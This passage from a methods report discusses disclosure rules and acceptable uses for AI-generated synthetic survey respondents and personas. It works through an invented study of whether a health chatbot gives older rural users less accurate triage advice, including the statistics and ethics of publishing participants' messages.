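None of the 63 papers included a statement about the researchers' own background. Forty-four linked to code on GitHub, but some of these repositories held only sample personas or incomplete scripts. A study can therefore be marked "yes" for sharing code even if nobody could repeat it.

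A study can also state its limits honestly and still mislead in its abstract, as the "Jimmy" study did. The checklist has no questions about whether members of the group have seen the personas or how the finished text compares with what members write. A team could base its personas on census data, answer the question about evidence well, and never notice that the model makes everyone over 70 write the same way.

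### Professional rules from 2025 and 2026

Pollsters have gone further than a voluntary checklist. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated respondents are not "participants", and researchers should not call data created by AI a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers who use such data must:

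- identify the AI-generated cases and describe how they produced them
- report the number of human responses
- make clear, if they mix the two, that not all respondents were human
- explain what the AI did, and how and at what stage people checked it
- acknowledge the limitations of the AI tools.

The requirement to explain how artificial samples were made is new, according to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026).

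An AAPOR task force proposed the main disclosure rules in May. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) also recommends reporting the model's version, the dates of use, the main prompts and any known biases, and urges journals to require this for publication. It advises against reporting the number of AI respondents, because that number is a poor indicator of quality. This fits Verasight's finding that simulating ten times as many people barely reduced the error.

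Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people entirely. Ideally, they would like every study that uses synthetic answers to include some human respondents for comparison. They also suspect that synthetic answers are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. If so, researchers will be most tempted to use personas for the groups that personas represent least accurately, and older people in remote places are a likely example.

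Market researchers have a separate code, which ESOMAR, their international association, maintains with the International Chamber of Commerce. Under the revised code, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), researchers must tell clients when they use a synthetic persona and how much human oversight there was. They must disclose any significant role of AI or synthetic data when they publish, and be open about suspected biases and gaps in how well the data represent the target group. If a synthetic persona collects data from people, for example as an interviewer, researchers must tell those people at the start.

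Some organisations that use polls have set their own rules. FiftyPlusOne leaves synthetic data out of its polling averages and election forecasts, according to its article *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*. An update to ISO 20252, the international standard for market and opinion research, was due in May 2026 and was to cover AI, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025*.

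These rules mostly concern honesty about methods. Under AAPOR's code, researchers must describe how people checked the AI's output, but a weak check would satisfy the rule if they described it accurately. The code also forbids practices that may humiliate participants, but it defines participants as the people a study measures, so it does not clearly protect a group that a persona mocks. A laboratory testing a chatbot on invented patients may also not regard its work as opinion research.

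### When a simulated focus group is acceptable

Disclosure shows what researchers did, but not whether they should have used personas. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose conditions for using personas in political parties' focus groups.

Novelli and colleagues' first condition concerns purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation, it needs a group of real people, however low the stakes. They argue that models tend to agree too readily, drift out of their assigned roles and suppress minority views, so a simulated discussion lacks the disagreement that the party wants to observe. The party can still use AI to draft questions or analyse the transcript.

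If the party only wants to compare a few options, such as three slogans, simulation may be acceptable. The requirements then rise with the cost of being wrong:

| If the result is wrong | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Little happens | Internal brainstorming | Personas invented from a prompt |
| The harm is limited and reversible | Drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on data about real voters, ideally corrected after a quick check with people |
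| The harm is wide or costly | Paid advertising | Personas corrected in this way, plus live groups or experiments before the party acts |

In an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli gave joining a political alliance as an example of a decision that should not rest on a simulated group. Novelli and colleagues also rule out some uses, such as simulating a rival party's voters to design attacks on it or using personas to discourage people from voting. For high-stakes work, they recommend an outside audit and separate teams to commission and interpret the simulation. This would make it harder for a faction to keep running simulations until one supports its position.

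The paper's distinction between exploring views and comparing options is useful, but its guidance for medium risk is unclear. In its worked scenario, a party choosing which messages to develop further faces medium risk. The general rule would allow personas based on voter data, yet in the scenario these personas are insufficient and the party turns to live groups. The scenario is also invented, so it illustrates the rules without showing that they lead to better decisions.

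The same logic applies outside politics. A health service could use personas to find confusing wording in a leaflet before showing it to patients, but not to find out what older villagers fear about going to hospital.

### An invented example: advice from a health chatbot

Suppose a team in northern England wants to know whether a health chatbot serves older rural people with little schooling worse than it serves others. To follow the checklist, the team must first define "serves." It picks one task, telling people how urgently they need care, and counts advice as correct if it matches what a panel of doctors decided beforehand.

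The target group is people over 70 who live in settlements of fewer than 3,000 people and left school by 15. The comparison group is graduates aged 25 to 40 who live in cities. Two groups are enough to show whether the chatbot serves one of them worse. To find out whether age, place or schooling causes any difference, the team would need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, one for each combination.

For the remaining items, the team records where every message came from and does not have users state their age or schooling. It publishes its instructions, its code, the chatbot's version and the dates of the test. It reports who paid for the study, which matters most if the chatbot's maker did, and whether anyone on the team has lived in a place like those in the study. It acknowledges that it scored only the chatbot's first reply, although a real user could answer a follow-up question. The conclusions the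 team can draw then depend on where the messages come from.

Suppose a team gives a model only a bare descriptor for each persona. The model writes 300 messages as "an older rural person with little schooling" and 300 as "a person". The chatbot's advice is correct for 70% of the first set and 90% of the second. The strongest claim the team can justify is "The chatbot gave correct advice for 70% of the messages a model wrote as 'an older rural person with little schooling', compared with 90% of those it wrote as 'a person'."

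That sentence does not describe how the chatbot treats real older rural people, but the result could still help the team decide what to look for in those people's messages.

The team pays 150 people from each group to write to the chatbot about six imaginary medical problems each. It presents the problems in pictures so that participants have to use their own words. Because the problems are imaginary, nobody has to reveal a real illness. The chatbot's advice is correct for 84% of the older group's 900 messages and 89% of the comparison group's.

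Six messages from one person are not six independent pieces of evidence, since someone who writes unclearly once may do so again. The standard error of the gap is therefore

√{D × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]}, where D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n is the number of messages per group, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.2, D is 2, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. Treating every message as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 2 to 8 points.

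The team can now write: "The chatbot gave correct advice for 84% of messages from our older rural participants with little schooling, 5 percentage points less than for young urban graduates (95% interval 0.5 to 9.5)." The word "our" limits the claim to the people who took part. If the team recruited them through libraries and lunch clubs, they may be more confident writers than their neighbours. With a random sample from a patient register and a good response rate, the team could make a claim about the whole group. Either way, it would not know what caused the gap.

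The team notices many local expressions in the real messages. In "My chest has been tight since tea", for example, "tea" means the evening meal, but a chatbot might take it to mean the drink. Such expressions appear in 300 of the older group's messages and 100 of the comparison group's. The team replaces them with standard ones, changes nothing else, and sends the chatbot both versions of each message.

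In the older group's 300 messages, correct answers rise from 222 (74%) to 258 (86%). The new wording fixes 44 answers and spoils 8. A chatbot may answer the same message differently on a second try, but random changes should fix about as many answers as they spoil. McNemar's test, which compares the two numbers, gives

z = (44 − 8) / √(44 + 8) = 5.0,

which is far above the usual cut-off of 1.96, though allowing for several messages from the same person would lower it somewhat. The comparison group gains 9 correct answers. Overall success is now 88% for the older group and 90% for the comparison group, so the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 2.

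This design supports a claim about cause: "Replacing local expressions with standard ones raised correct advice from 74% to 86% in the older participants' messages that contained them, and reduced the gap between our two groups from 5 points to 2." Each message is compared with its own edited version, so the writer and the illness stay the same. But the claim covers only this feature. Spelling mistakes might do no harm alone but a lot of harm alongside local expressions, and testing every combination of five features would take 2⁵ = 32 versions of each message.

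The team should generally remove features from real messages rather than add them. To remove "since tea", they only have to replace it with a standard equivalent. To add rural speech to a graduate's message, someone has to imitate it, which could bring back the stereotypes that the real messages were meant to avoid.

### Where members of the group should review the work

The team could pay a dozen older residents who wrote none of the messages to review the study at three points.

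Residents can first question what counts as good advice before the team collects any data. The doctors may decide that "Go to hospital tonight" is correct, but a resident without a car might point out that the last bus leaves at six. The team could then score separately whether people can follow the advice.

The second comes after editing, when residents check that the new wording means the same as the old. A researcher from elsewhere could easily change "since tea" to "since I drank some tea" and make the message worse.

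The third is before publication, when they read the conclusions and the examples. They may disagree with one another, so the team should report their objections, including any it did not accept, and what it changed in response.

### How to publish examples without spreading mockery

Readers need to see some messages to judge the study, but odd spelling can make the writer look ridiculous. The team can reduce this risk by choosing examples at random from the chatbot's failures, and saying so, instead of picking the most colourful ones. It can also include failures from both groups and print the chatbot's wrong advice and the doctors' answer next to each message, so that readers see the chatbot's mistake and not just the unusual writing.

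Participants should see their messages as the team plans to print them, and be able to refuse publication. The ICC/ESOMAR code requires researchers to get consent before publishing anyone's personal data. AAPOR's members commit to considering whether readily available AI tools could identify a participant. Even without such tools, a neighbour in a village of 400 people might recognise a participant from an unusual phrase.

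Caricatures written by a model need different treatment, since nobody can consent for an invented person. If the exaggeration is the finding, the team can quote the few words that show it, label them as a model's output and report how often they occurred. A full biography like Jimmy's does not belong in a press release or a slide, where people may see it without the explanation.

This restraint conflicts with the advice from Batzner and colleagues to release complete sets of personas instead of selected examples. Other researchers need the complete sets to find repetition and errors. The team could publish its code and summary figures openly, and give the full set of messages to researchers who agree not to identify the writers or reprint messages without permission. This would make the study slightly harder to check, but that seems reasonable when the messages come from real people.
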